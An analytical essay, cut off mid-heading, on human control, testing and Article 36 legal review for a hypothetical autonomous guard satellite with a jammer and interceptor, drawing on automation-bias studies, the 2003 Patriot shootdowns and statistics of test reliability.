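An interceptor leaves the operator less time to decide than a jammer because it has to fly to the target, which takes 40 seconds over 20 kilometres at 500 metres per second. Earlier detection gains much more time than a faster communications link. If an object is approaching at 1.5 kilometres per second, detecting it at 500 kilometres instead of 50 gives the operator five minutes instead of ten seconds.

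How long an operator needs depends on the decision. Seconds may be enough to tell one shape from another, but to judge whether a commercial craft is a military objective, the operator has to find out who is using it, which usually means asking someone. With 75 minutes, the operator can consult a lawyer and telephone the craft's owner. Seven minutes might be enough if the intelligence is ready and the right people are on duty. In ten seconds, the operator can only accept or reject what the screen shows.

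### When the operator cannot reach the satellite

A single ground station can communicate with a satellite in low orbit for roughly ten minutes of a 90-minute orbit. The Earth turns beneath the orbit, so the satellite may miss the station on its next pass. Even if it doesn't, the gap lasts about 80 minutes, in which a craft closing at 10 metres per second covers 48 kilometres. Nearly all of a slow approach could happen while nobody on the ground can see it or send a command.

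The few minutes that Bratu and Azcárate Ortega expect an operator to have in low orbit might be enough if the operator is prepared and in contact with the satellite, but are useless if the next contact is an hour away.

Relay satellites can close most of the gaps in contact with a low satellite. Signals sent through a relay in geostationary orbit take about half a second for the round trip, which is still short. A guard satellite in geostationary orbit does not need a relay, because it is always in view of a well-placed ground station. A craft behind the Moon has no direct link to Earth.

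Jamming can cut the link in any orbit, and an enemy planning an attack has good reason to start with it. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) expect jamming, the pace of combat and the number of staff needed to push the United States away from human approval. Their argument about pace is strong for fast crossings and weak for slow approaches in the geostationary ring. Staffing depends on how long the weapon stays active. Keeping one operator on duty takes nine eight-hour shifts for 72 hours and 1,095 for a year. But if the operator will have an hour or more to decide, they could be on call instead of sitting at a screen.

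If contact fails under approval, the guard does nothing and the communications satellite loses its protection, whereas under supervision the guard carries on unsupervised and becomes fully autonomous, although nobody has decided that it should. The commander should decide beforehand which would be worse.

### How approval becomes a formality

Under approval, a person judges a particular craft on current information, and an attack cannot happen through inattention. These advantages disappear if the operator approves everything. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes how this can happen when a system keeps producing recommendations. The system's output determines how much each officer has to check, so officers have least time to step in when events move fastest. They approve more often as the system becomes more reliable and as approving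 becomes routine. Once they approve nearly everything, the system is in effect making the decisions.

The best-known alleged example is Israel's use of AI to recommend targets in Gaza. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports that officers approved recommendations in as little as 20 seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They suggest that use of the system reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, longer checks of each target might have changed little, because commanders had already made the important choice.

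Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies in which experts did work like their own found much weaker bias or none. Operators of a guard satellite would be specialists, so the online studies probably overstate the problem for them.

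Kahn and colleagues tested people closer to the job. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds per picture to judge whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. In most rounds, a supposed AI or human analyst then gave advice that was randomly right or wrong, and the person could change their answer.

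On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all rounds, including those in which the AI was right, against 9.0 per cent for the public. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the researchers' statistical model puts the rates at 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Cadets given bad advice therefore switched to a wrong answer about one time in twelve, even though the picture contained the evidence against it.

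Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this figure is probably too high as a measure of distrust. With 236 cadets, five easier pictures each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 520 rounds with AI advice, and the researchers count 516. They seem to have included every such round, even those where a cadet was right from the start and kept the answer. They acknowledge that the measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

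A larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), gave serving soldiers a more realistic task. Its two experiments used a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting, and 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part, according to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The gap was widest where many civilians might suffer, and it vanished when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

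These results count against the assumption that soldiers simply obey machines, but they do not settle whether approval would work for the guard satellite. The Israeli experiments compared trust in two sources, so officers may have approved too many strikes from both. Neither study followed an operator through months of correct alarms. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. Operators may therefore check a very reliable guard satellite's alarms less carefully, including the false ones.

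Operators can also wrongly overrule a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### Supervision and the Patriot shootings

Supervision suits attacks that are too fast or too numerous for an operator to approve each shot. Schmitt and Thurnher observe that the only substantive difference between a supervised weapon and a fully autonomous one is a person who monitors it carefully and can override it. If that person lacks the time, information or attention to intervene, the supervised weapon is in practice fully autonomous.

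Patriot shot down two allied aircraft in its 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began its descent, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists what went wrong. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of friendly aircraft. The Tornado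 did not answer the identification signal, probably because of a power failure that its own crew could not see. If the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The operators had a minute, which could have been enough, but all their information came from the machine they were supposed to be checking. The missing reply looked like confirmation, but it could have meant either an enemy or a broken transmitter. The guard's operator would be in a similar position if a craft failed to answer a radio call and the only other evidence was the guard's own tracking.

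Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby but leaving the system in automatic mode. Hawley thinks they wanted a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then made a false ballistic missile appear on the screen. The battalion's tactical director, the officer coordinating the launchers, ordered crews to bring them "to ready", intending only to prepare. The director either didn't know or had forgotten that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire by itself. One fired and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. Patriot allows an operator to abort a missile in flight, and an Army board later decided that there had been enough evidence to do so. Hawley regards that judgement as hindsight.

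People disagree about the cause. A US Central Command investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Hawley blames the Army for trusting the automation naively and preparing its crews badly. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) puts more weight on a disconnect between Army users and software contractors during Patriot's development. The British findings support both explanations, since the criteria were too broad and the crews had learned not to question them. Better training alone would not have given the operators a second source of information.

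Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks near-complete automation made sense for Safeguard, because the alternative was a nuclear strike and there was little else to hit by mistake. That level of automation suited Patriot poorly because friendly aircraft shared its airspace. The geostationary ring is more like Patriot's airspace in this respect, because repair craft and other countries' satellites are close by.

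Long, uneventful watches are a further problem. The general who asked for a review of the shootings described the work to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A supervisor's typical mistake is to miss the moment to step in. The West Point experiment could not measure that because its participants always received a prompt and never had to notice a problem themselves.

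### Authorising attacks in advance

Advance authorisation lets people deliberate before an attack that will happen quickly or out of contact. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, argues for it in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by CNAS, a Washington research institute. His example is a bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, each of which finds its own target within seconds. Approving every hit would take 40 operators. He also warns that a blanket rule requiring a person at every step could push commanders back to less precise weapons that harm more civilians. He considers human judgement sufficient if the engagement follows directly from a deliberate decision to carry out a lawful attack.

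That argument is convincing for the bomb, because someone chose that group of vehicles and little can change in a few seconds. But Arrangement B leaves up to 72 hours between decision and effect, and nobody has chosen a particular craft. A better comparison is the CAPTOR mine, another of Work's examples, which waited on the seabed during the Cold War and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of an enemy submarine. Work considers the risk of error extremely low because the mine ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. The geostationary ring has civilian traffic, so the risk of error there cannot be assumed to be as low.

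*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) makes the most detailed proposal for deciding in advance. It adapts the advance care directive, in which patients state the treatment they want if they later cannot decide. A commander would sign an advance control directive before sending out an autonomous weapon. The directive would state what the weapon can do, the conditions it is meant for, the missions and limits the commander authorises, the legal obligations, who is responsible for which functions, and what records the weapon must keep.

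The planning before the signature matters most. The commander, lawyers, engineers and other experts would run the weapon through simulated scenarios, slowing down fast engagements and speeding up slow ones so that people can follow them. Devitt adds that a commander who has received only partial information has not really made the decision, just as a patient cannot consent on the basis of misleading advice. Such planning answers much of the worry that an operator may switch on a profile without understanding it.

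The proposal is weaker when events depart from the plan, as Devitt's own medical evidence shows. Many studies have failed to link advance care directives to the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and real cases rarely match what people imagined. Devitt replies that commanders can restrict a machine to a few predictable functions, and that it will not change its mind. But keeping to the plan is a disadvantage if the plan no longer fits. The guard may have nobody to interpret its directive when a craft appears, as doctors and relatives can for a patient at the bedside.

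Suppose the state writes such a directive for arrangement B after simulating approaches of up to 50 metres per second. On the second day a craft approaches at 200. The guard's sensors can measure that speed, so the directive can limit the guard to alerting the operator in such a case. Devitt's scheme includes this kind of comparison between expected and actual conditions.

If a neighbouring satellite breaks down on the second day and its owner hires a repair craft whose approach matches the profile, the guard will jam it. If the two states agree a ceasefire, the guard will keep enforcing its wartime directive. The sensors would record nothing unusual in either case. An enemy who learns the profile could also stay just outside it, for instance by approaching more slowly than the profile specifies.

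An advance directive can provide for surprises that the device's sensors detect, but not for changes in ownership, purpose or politics. It should name the people on the ground who will watch for such changes and can cancel the authorisation. Cancelling requires a working link to the device. If the link may be down for the whole period, the commander should authorise only what would still be acceptable if several of the facts behind the directive proved false.

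### The choice for the guard satellite

Most approaches to the guard would be slow, and the ground station would normally be in constant contact, so approval is feasible and arrangement A should be the starting point. The numbers do not justify arrangement C, because a team that can stay on call for 72 hours can do so for a year with more operators to share the shifts.

The best argument for advance authorisation is that the operator may lose the link to the guard satellite. The state could require approval while the link works and issue a directive that lets the satellite jam without approval only when the link fails. This would limit the satellite's independence to the period when it is useful. However, an enemy could trigger autonomous operation by jamming the link, and planners should assume that this will happen.

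Fast crossings are a poor argument for B, although they leave the operator almost no time to respond. Jamming the control link does little against an object that is already coasting towards a collision or that steers by its own cameras. An interceptor might stop such an object but would scatter fragments in the ring. Moving the communications satellite out of the way, as automated collision-avoidance systems already do elsewhere, would be safer if the warning came early enough.

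The choice could be different in low orbit, where even a slow approach may happen out of contact if there are no relays. A state that wants approval there has to pay for relays or more ground stations.

### Telling real supervision from nominal supervision

A reviewer can start with the time between the moment the operator has a clear picture of the situation and the last moment when a command can still change the result. The reviewer should measure this time in exercises and look at the worst cases, because the average will include many slow approaches that were never difficult.

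The operator also needs at least one source of information that does not depend on the guard's own sensors and software, such as tracking from the ground, another satellite's cameras or a telephone line to the owners of nearby craft. Two displays fed by the same sensor count as one source.

The abort has to work under realistic conditions, with interference on the link and the interceptor already in flight. If the interceptor flies for 40 seconds and the operator needs 30 to notice a mistake, the operator has 10 left to decide and send the command. The operator must also know which mode the device is in and what each command will do. The F/A-18 was lost because an order to prepare to fire caused the system to fire.

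*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* recommends recording how often operators reject a recommendation and why. These records are hard to interpret, because a year without refusals could mean that the device was always right or that nobody was checking. To help distinguish the two, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that operators record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation and give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and that auditors then examine a sample of the agreements.

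Reviewers can also copy the West Point method and slip false recommendations into exercises. An operator who notices only half of them has about one chance in a thousand of catching ten out of ten, so a perfect score would be good evidence that the operator isn't simply approving whatever the system recommends. But an operator who catches 90 per cent would still get a perfect score about a third of the time. To distinguish that operator from a nearly infallible one, reviewers need many more false recommendations, spread over ordinary shifts so that operators don't know when they are being tested.

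## Testing the sensors, targeting system and ammunition

Exercises with false recommendations test the operator, but the device also needs testing because the operator depends on how it behaves after activation. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as the ability to override a machine, from indirect control, which is the trust people can place in its performance. That trust is justified only to the extent that evidence supports it. For weapons, the law requires this evidence mainly through the weapons review.

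### Which states have to review their weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

The International Institute of Space Law's *Final Report of the Working Group on Legal Aspects of AI* (2025) attributes the duty to review new weapons to Article 36 of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. That 1980 treaty, under which states have debated autonomous weapons since 2014, has no Article 36. The mistake is understandable because the treaty has its own Protocol I, which bans weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, and in 2001 the treaty's parties urged other states to carry out reviews like those in Additional Protocol I.

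The clause that limits the Protocol's rules on attacks to land, air or sea warfare does not affect Article 36, which is in a different part of the Protocol. The reviewer must also apply any other international law that binds the state, including the Outer Space Treaty.

The vast majority of states are parties to Additional Protocol I, according to the ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons*. The exceptions matter in space because they include the United States and India, two of the four states that have destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile. The other two, China and Russia, are parties.

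Some lawyers think the duty to review new weapons also binds states that have not joined the Protocol. Lawand (2006), in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, written for the ICRC, argues that states may not use illegal weapons, so they must check whether new ones are legal. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) similarly treats Article 36 as part of the customary duty to carry out legal rules in good faith. The United States, which is not a party, has had a formal review procedure since 1974, three years before the Protocol was adopted.

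Many states that are required to review new weapons may be doing little. In 2006 Lawand listed only six states that had shown the ICRC their review procedures: Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States. France and the United Kingdom said they carried out reviews but did not share their instructions. The list may well be longer now, but states do not have to publish their findings, so outsiders will rarely know whether a state has reviewed a particular space weapon or what it concluded.

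### The steps of a review

Article 36 does not prescribe a method. Lawand's guide supplies most of the detail, and it adapts fairly easily to the guard satellite.

The reviewer starts with the stated use, because a weapon may be lawful in one use and unlawful in another. The state has to assess the normal or expected use and need not foresee every misuse. For the guard satellite, the description should give the orbit, the kinds of target, how long one activation lasts and every mode the device can run in. The jammer needs a review, like the interceptor, because the guide covers non-lethal weapons.

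The review should also cover modes that nobody plans to use. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone, although operators reportedly still make the final decision to engage. If the guard's software includes arrangement C and only a standing order keeps it off, another order can turn it on, so the reviewer should either assess C or require engineers to remove it.

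A military repair craft with a robotic arm is a harder case because it may not be a weapon. In *Autonomous systems, private actors, outer space and war*, Massingham and Stephens ask whether a state needs an Article 36 review before launching an autonomous system. They consider a close assessment prudent even if Article 36 does not formally require one.

Next, the reviewer checks for treaties that ban the weapon outright. Conventional weapons in orbit pass this check. A laser aimed at a satellite's camera would also pass, because the ban on blinding lasers protects only human eyesight.

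Reviewers then apply the general rules, relying on test evidence. Lawand lists the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, including its failure rates, and the area the weapon covers. The reviewing authority should be able to order further tests. A state that buys a weapon cannot rely on the manufacturer's view that it is legal, or on another state's review.

The reviewer also considers whether the user can limit the weapon's foreseeable effects to the target or control them in time and space, how long any environmental damage would last, and whether it could be reversed. Lawand wrote these questions with the Earth in mind, but they fit orbital debris well. The Protocol prohibits weapons whose effects the user cannot limit as the law requires, and this rule is the most likely to cause problems for an interceptor.

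Finally, the reviewer can approve the weapon, reject it, ask for changes or attach conditions. Lawand thinks a state should stop buying or developing a weapon that its reviewer finds unlawful, and that commanders should receive any conditions as part of the rules of engagement. For example, a reviewer might approve the guard's interceptor only for orbits where fragments would fall back to Earth quickly.

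### What sensors can learn about a distant satellite

Identifying a spacecraft usually begins with its orbit. The US military publishes a catalogue of tracked objects, and trackers who have followed a craft continuously since launch know which one it is. They can lose it when it manoeuvres, and must then work out which of the objects they find later is the same craft. A launch that releases several satellites at once causes similar confusion.

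From the ground, a satellite in the geostationary ring usually appears as a point of light. At that distance, a telescope with a one-metre mirror cannot separate details less than about 24 metres apart, even in perfectly clear air. But the point's brightness changes as the satellite turns. Regular flashes suggest that it is tumbling, while a smooth nightly pattern suggests panels that follow the Sun. Analysts can compare the pattern with those of known models, but they cannot easily distinguish two satellites of the same model this way.

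Radio signals can help identify a satellite's owner, because states file the frequencies their satellites will use with the International Telecommunication Union. The form of a signal may also show whether the satellite is relaying television or sending images. Encryption hides the content, and a spacecraft that does not transmit provides no signal to analyze.

An observer learns most about the hardware from close-range images. A camera with a 10-centimetre lens could in principle separate details about 34 centimetres apart at 50 kilometres, and about 3 centimetres apart at 5 kilometres. The guard could therefore recognise antennas, engines and a robotic arm at close range in good light.

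Purpose is harder to establish, because much of the hardware has several uses. In early 2022 the Chinese satellite Shijian-21 docked with a dead navigation satellite and towed it out of the geostationary ring. This matched the mission China had announced, which was to test ways of dealing with debris. But a craft that can tow a dead satellite could presumably tow a live one, and even a perfect photograph of its arm would not show which use was intended.

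Sensors measure position, speed, heat, light and radio emissions, but they cannot detect intent, which is what the people controlling a craft plan to do next. The same measurements can fit several plans. Suppose a craft approaches a communications satellite at 10 metres per second, and its engines can slow it by 0.1 metres per second every second. It can start braking as late as 500 metres from the satellite and still stop in time. Until then, it can follow the same path whether its controllers plan to dock with the satellite or ram it.

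The guard must start jamming before the object comes within 5 kilometres. On these figures, that is 4.5 kilometres before a repair approach and an attack have to look different. Careful repair operators brake in stages and much earlier than they have to, so early braking is good evidence that a craft is harmless, but the fact that a craft has not yet braked is much weaker evidence that it is hostile.

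### What automated collision avoidance shows

Automated systems already make many decisions about approaching objects. SpaceX satellites made tens of thousands of collision-avoidance manoeuvres in the first half of 2024, according to Ormsbee. SpaceX reported to the US communications regulator about 50,000 manoeuvres in the six months to May 2024 and about 144,000, or nearly 800 a day, in the same months a year later. The constellation had grown, and SpaceX moves its satellites when the chance of collision is much lower than the one in 10,000 that operators have traditionally used as a threshold.

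This is an impressive record of automation, but it is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears, because a poor system could easily have had the same clean record. Most of these satellites would have missed each other anyway. If each manoeuvre removed a one-in-a-million chance of collision, skipping all 144,000 would have created only about a 13 per cent chance of any collision.

A different weakness appeared in 2021, when SpaceX and OneWeb disagreed about how dangerous an encounter between a Starlink satellite and a OneWeb satellite had been, even though both companies had tracking data. OneWeb said SpaceX had switched off its automatic avoidance system so that OneWeb could steer around the Starlink satellite, a sensible precaution because two craft that dodge independently can collide. SpaceX later told the regulator that there had been no near miss.

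Avoiding a collision is much easier than deciding whether an object is hostile. To avoid a collision, software needs two predicted paths and an estimate of their uncertainty, regardless of who owns the other object or why it is there. An unnecessary dodge usually uses only a little fuel. Engineers can later compare the predicted path with the one the object actually took, whereas nobody may ever find out whether a craft that turned away had meant to attack.

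China's space station manoeuvred twice in 2021 to avoid Starlink satellites. Ormsbee reports that a Chinese source asked whether SpaceX was deliberately testing China's sensitivity to close approaches. The station could move to safety without knowing whether the approaches were deliberate, but a weapon guarding it would have needed to know.

Automated collision avoidance may make targeting harder, because each manoeuvre is a sudden but harmless change of course. IISL's report describes a hypothetical defensive satellite that misreads a civilian satellite's manoeuvres as hostile and destroys it. Innocent manoeuvres are now so common in low orbit that a reviewer should insist on testing the device against a large sample of them.

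### Testing the targeting system

The targeting system has almost no real attacks to learn from. No state is known to have used an anti-satellite weapon against another state's object in orbit, so nearly every example of a hostile approach comes from a simulation, an exercise or a guess about what an enemy would do. There is more real data on harmless approaches, but it comes mostly from ordinary traffic and includes few repair missions. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega add that AI systems are probabilistic and can behave unpredictably.

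Engineers can read a simple targeting rule based on speed, direction and distance and work out exactly which paths match it. They cannot do this with a neural network that has learned to recognise threats from thousands of examples. The network may perform better on average, but reviewers have to infer its behaviour from tests. The simple rule can still misjudge who is dangerous, but reviewers can see beforehand how it could go wrong.

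Radiation can also cause errors. A charged particle can flip a stored bit, which may crash the computer or silently change a number in the targeting software. Designers use radiation-hardened chips, memory that corrects errors, and several computers whose results are compared so that the majority result is used. These measures reduce speed, use more power or add weight. The limits that Bratu and Azcárate Ortega described in mid-2025 have begun to ease. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia data-centre chip. However, it flies in low orbit, while the geostationary ring passes through the outer radiation belt.

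A reviewer should ask for tests on the computer that will fly, including tests in a particle beam, because running the software on a desktop machine only shows what it does when the hardware works.

An enemy will try to deceive the guard. A hostile craft could copy the shape, signals and approach speed of a commercial repair vehicle, or send false position data. An enemy could also try to make the guard jam a neutral satellite, to cause a diplomatic crisis for the guard's owner. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires confidence that a weapon will work against adversaries who adapt and take realistic countermeasures. To gain that confidence, the state needs a separate team that tries to fool the guard. The team needs access to the target profile, since an enemy may eventually obtain it.

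The device will also meet conditions that its testers left out. For about six weeks around each equinox, satellites in the geostationary ring pass through the Earth's shadow every day for up to 70 minutes. An approaching craft then goes dark and begins to cool. A sensor tested only in June would first meet these conditions in September, perhaps during a war. Solar storms and ageing cameras cause similar problems.

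The American directive requires a weapon to stop or ask the operator if it cannot complete an engagement within the intended time, area and other limits. Testers can check this by giving the device situations outside its limits and counting how often it stops or asks. This test works only for limits that the device can measure, such as darkness, distance or unusual speed, and a disguised craft may look normal to it.

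### Comparing the interceptor, the laser and the jammer

The ammunition determines how bad a mistake will be. A reviewer can compare the guard's two weapons with a laser the state might have chosen instead.

| | Interceptor | Laser | Jammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the operator stop it partway? | Only if it has an abort function | Yes, if the control link works | Yes, if the control link works |
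| Does the target recover? | No | Usually after dazzling, but not after damage | Usually, once the signal stops |
| Who else might it harm? | Any satellite whose orbit the fragments cross | Few others, unless the target breaks up | Users of the same frequencies within the beam |
| What is hardest to test? | How a real satellite breaks apart | When an enemy's camera burns out | What the target does without its link |

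The best-known recent interceptor test is Russia's destruction of its satellite Cosmos 1408 in November 2021. US Space Command soon reported more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris, and later catalogues listed about 1,800. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their docked capsules. The satellite was only about 480 kilometres up, so air resistance has since brought most of the tracked pieces down. China's 2007 test, at roughly 860 kilometres, left more than 3,000 tracked pieces, most of which were still in orbit over a decade later.

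These counts do not apply directly to the guard satellite, because its interceptor would hit much more slowly. In NASA's standard breakup model, a collision shatters a satellite completely if it delivers more than 40 joules per gram of the satellite's mass. A 10-kilogram interceptor that strikes a two-tonne satellite at 500 metres per second delivers about 0.6 joules per gram. That collision would probably produce far fewer pieces than the Russian test, although it could still tear off a solar panel or burst a fuel tank.

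Even a few fragments would be a serious hazard in the geostationary ring, where there is no air to slow them. A fragment that leaves the target just 1 metre per second faster drifts about 260 kilometres a day relative to the satellites in the ring. It returns to the ring's height at a different place on each orbit and passes the whole ring in a little under three years. Trackers can routinely follow objects down to about 10 centimetres across in low orbit but only down to about a metre in the ring, so operators would have no warning of most fragments.

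Evidence is hard to get because a realistic test would create the debris that worries the reviewer. Engineers can strike mock satellites in a laboratory and model the rest. In an Article 36 review, the uncertainty should count against the interceptor in the ring, because the state has to show that it can limit the weapon's effects. IISL's working group goes further and suggests that a ban could cover autonomous weapons that destroy spacecraft and create debris.

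A laser that only dazzles a camera leaves no fragments. The point at which dazzling becomes permanent damage depends on the target's lenses, filters and detector, and an enemy is unlikely to share those details. Testers can therefore measure the beam accurately and still not know whether its effect is reversible.

The jammer is the easiest of the three to test. Engineers can measure its beam before launch and calculate which neighbouring satellites it will reach. A one-metre dish transmitting at 12 gigahertz produces a main beam about 1.5 kilometres wide at a distance of 50 kilometres, and about 30 kilometres wide at 1,000 kilometres. Any receiver in the beam tuned to the same frequency may lose its signal, including those on satellites far behind the target. Tests of the jammer cannot show what a particular craft will do when its link fails, so the collision risk raised earlier remains.

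### How many tests are enough

If the guard's targeting system never fails in 300 test runs, its failure rate is still probably not zero, so the reviewer needs to know how high it could be.

If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, so after n tests without a failure the reviewer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This limit is 10 per cent for 30 tests and 1 per cent for 300. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

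A 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were as high as 3/n, n tests would all succeed only about one time in twenty. A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so a reviewer who wanted a limit of one in a thousand would then need about 4,700 tests in all.

A low failure rate can still produce many false alarms. If the guard mistakes one harmless approach in 100 for an attack, recognises 99 of every 100 attacks, and meets 1,000 harmless craft for each attacker, it will raise about ten false alarms for every correct alarm. The reviewer needs separate rates for missed attacks and false alarms, as well as an estimate of how common each kind of approach will be.

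Nobody can fly 3,000 realistic approaches in the geostationary ring, so most tests will be simulations. A computer can run a million of these overnight, but the 3/n rule is valid only if each test is an independent sample of the conditions the weapon will meet, and simulated tests often are not.

Test runs may not be independent. Suppose engineers write 20 scenarios and run each one 150 times with small changes in speed and angle, producing 3,000 results. If the device handles one version of a scenario correctly, it will probably handle the other 149 correctly too. In the extreme case, the reviewer has only 20 independent tests and an upper limit of about 15 per cent on the failure rate.

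Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for unrelated results and 1 for identical ones. With m runs for each scenario, n results count as roughly n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent tests. Here, a correlation of only 0.1 reduces 3,000 results to about 190 and raises the limit from 0.1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. If no test fails, testers cannot estimate ρ from the failures and need other evidence, such as how the device's confidence varies within and between scenarios.

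Simulations may also be unrepresentative. If the simulator shows every satellite in clear sunlight, even a million runs will not show how the device performs in the Earth's shadow. The problem is worse if the same simulator produced the training data, because the device may have learned features that exist only in the simulation. Testers can check how realistic the simulator is by simulating approaches that have already happened in orbit and comparing the device's readings with those recorded at the time.

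Repeating the same tests can make a device look more reliable than it is. When engineers find a failure, they fix it and rerun the tests until the device passes them all. The 3/n rule does not apply to that final clean run, because the engineers have fitted the device to the tests. The state should keep a set of scenarios that the developers never see and use each one only once.

Even a perfect sample would not show how a weapon performs against a clever enemy. The rule gives an estimate of how often the weapon fails in conditions drawn at random, but an enemy looks for a condition in which it always fails and then repeats it. A reviewer should therefore treat the failure rate in ordinary traffic and the results of deliberate deception as separate findings, because no number of clean runs in ordinary traffic makes up for a trick that works every time.

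### Reviewing the weapon again after a change

An approval covers the weapon that the reviewer examined. Lawand calls for a new review when a state modifies a weapon or when new evidence about its performance or effects appears, even after purchase. The American directive requires testers to examine any changes made after the first operational tests. Senior officials must approve the weapon again if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside the original approval.

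It is hard to decide which software changes invalidate earlier tests. If engineers raise the speed limit in the guard's approach profile from 50 to 60 metres per second, they can identify every path that newly matches it and test those. But retraining a neural network can change its response to any input, including ones that the device handled correctly before. Unless engineers can show otherwise, the reviewer should assume that the old tests no longer count and reset n to zero. Testers can reuse the simulator, but they need new unseen scenarios.

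Letting the device keep learning in orbit would be even worse. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega warn that self-learning systems can behave unexpectedly and cause unintended escalation. A guard satellite that kept adjusting its own targeting software would soon differ from the one that passed the review. The simplest condition is that the device stops learning after approval and the reviewer checks every update.

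Pentagon software rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 require people to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to write or test the software. A weapons reviewer could use these records to see what has changed since the last approval.

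Armed forces also want faster approvals. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons, signed in September 2026. The memorandum calls for lawyers to finish a review within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and it bars repeat safety reviews of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Vincent's (2026) *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* reports that the defence secretary replaced the text in November, so these details may have changed.

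The memorandum does not cover space weapons. If the Pentagon applied a similar deadline to them, 10 days might be enough to read a complete file on the guard satellite. The greater danger would be a file that lists 3,000 clean simulations but not how many scenarios they came from.

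## Setting limits that make up for what the device cannot do

How much testing a device needs depends on what the operator leaves it to decide. If the guard satellite may jam only one named enemy craft, it has to keep track of that craft and little else. If it may spend a year engaging anything that looks hostile, it has to classify every approaching object correctly, including kinds nobody foresaw. An operator who can't improve the device can still give it fewer and easier judgements to make.

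### Three groups of measures

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, sorts the possible limits into three groups. Controls on the weapon restrict its targets, area, duration and effects, and include mechanisms that switch it off. Controls on the environment keep civilians and the weapon apart. Controls through human–machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon and step in.

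One group of controls can partly make up for weakness in another. If an enemy is likely to jam the control link, for example, the user can't rely on supervision and needs tighter restrictions on targets and better fail-safes. Boulanin and colleagues still expect most situations to require all three groups. They tested their scheme on invented scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, so it needs some adaptation for orbit.

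Governments have discussed similar limits. The *Rolling text* (2025) is a negotiating draft from the GGE on LAWS, the group of government experts on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It calls on states to limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. It gives no figures, so under such a rule each armed force would have to choose its own.

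### What a target profile catches

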